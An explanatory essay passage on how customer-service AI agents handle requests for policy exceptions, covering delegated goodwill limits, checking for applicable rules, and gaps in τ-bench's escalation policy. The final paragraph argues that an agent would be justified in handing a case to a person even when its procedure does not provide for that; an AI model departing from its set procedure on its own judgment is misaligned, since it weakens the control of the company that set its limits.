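The usual reply is that exceptions should be left to people with the authority to grant them, and there are good reasons for this beyond respect for the hierarchy. The agent hears only one side and may be unable to check whether the website was down. If a false story works once, other customers can repeat it to the same agent thousands of times. An agent that makes exceptions for whoever argues best also favors persistent customers over patient ones.

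People with that authority can delegate some of it in advance, as companies do with human staff. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), agents handling complaints can offer up to $200 in goodwill per case, a limit meant to approximate the authority of frontline employees. With such a limit, an agent could give Ethan Martin a certificate without breaking a rule, because the company would have given it limited authority to decide.

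An agent should also check that the case really is an exception. Sometimes the rules seem to conflict with decent treatment only because the agent hasn't found the rule that applies. Sierra found that the strongest agents searched the bank's documents again when a customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency, because a different procedure might apply. Weaker agents kept to their original plan.

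The reply fails if the request for an exception can't reach anyone. The airline policy in τ-bench requires the agent to deny forbidden requests and lets it transfer a customer to a human only when it can't handle the request with its own tools, so the passenger who missed the deadline would probably be refused and have no one to appeal to. The company could fix this by adding one sentence that tells agents to transfer customers who report a fault on the company's side. Without that sentence, the agent should still refuse the cancellation and say that it can't cancel the booking. It shouldn't say that nobody can, because the policy rules out help from human staff only in particular cases, such as changing the number of passengers on a booking.

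The agent has more reason to depart from the procedure if the customer may have a legal right to the refund, because a company's policy can't remove that right. It shouldn't pay the refund based on its own reading of the law, which could be wrong, but it also shouldn't tell the customer that they have no claim. It would be justified in passing the case to a person even if the procedure doesn't provide for that.
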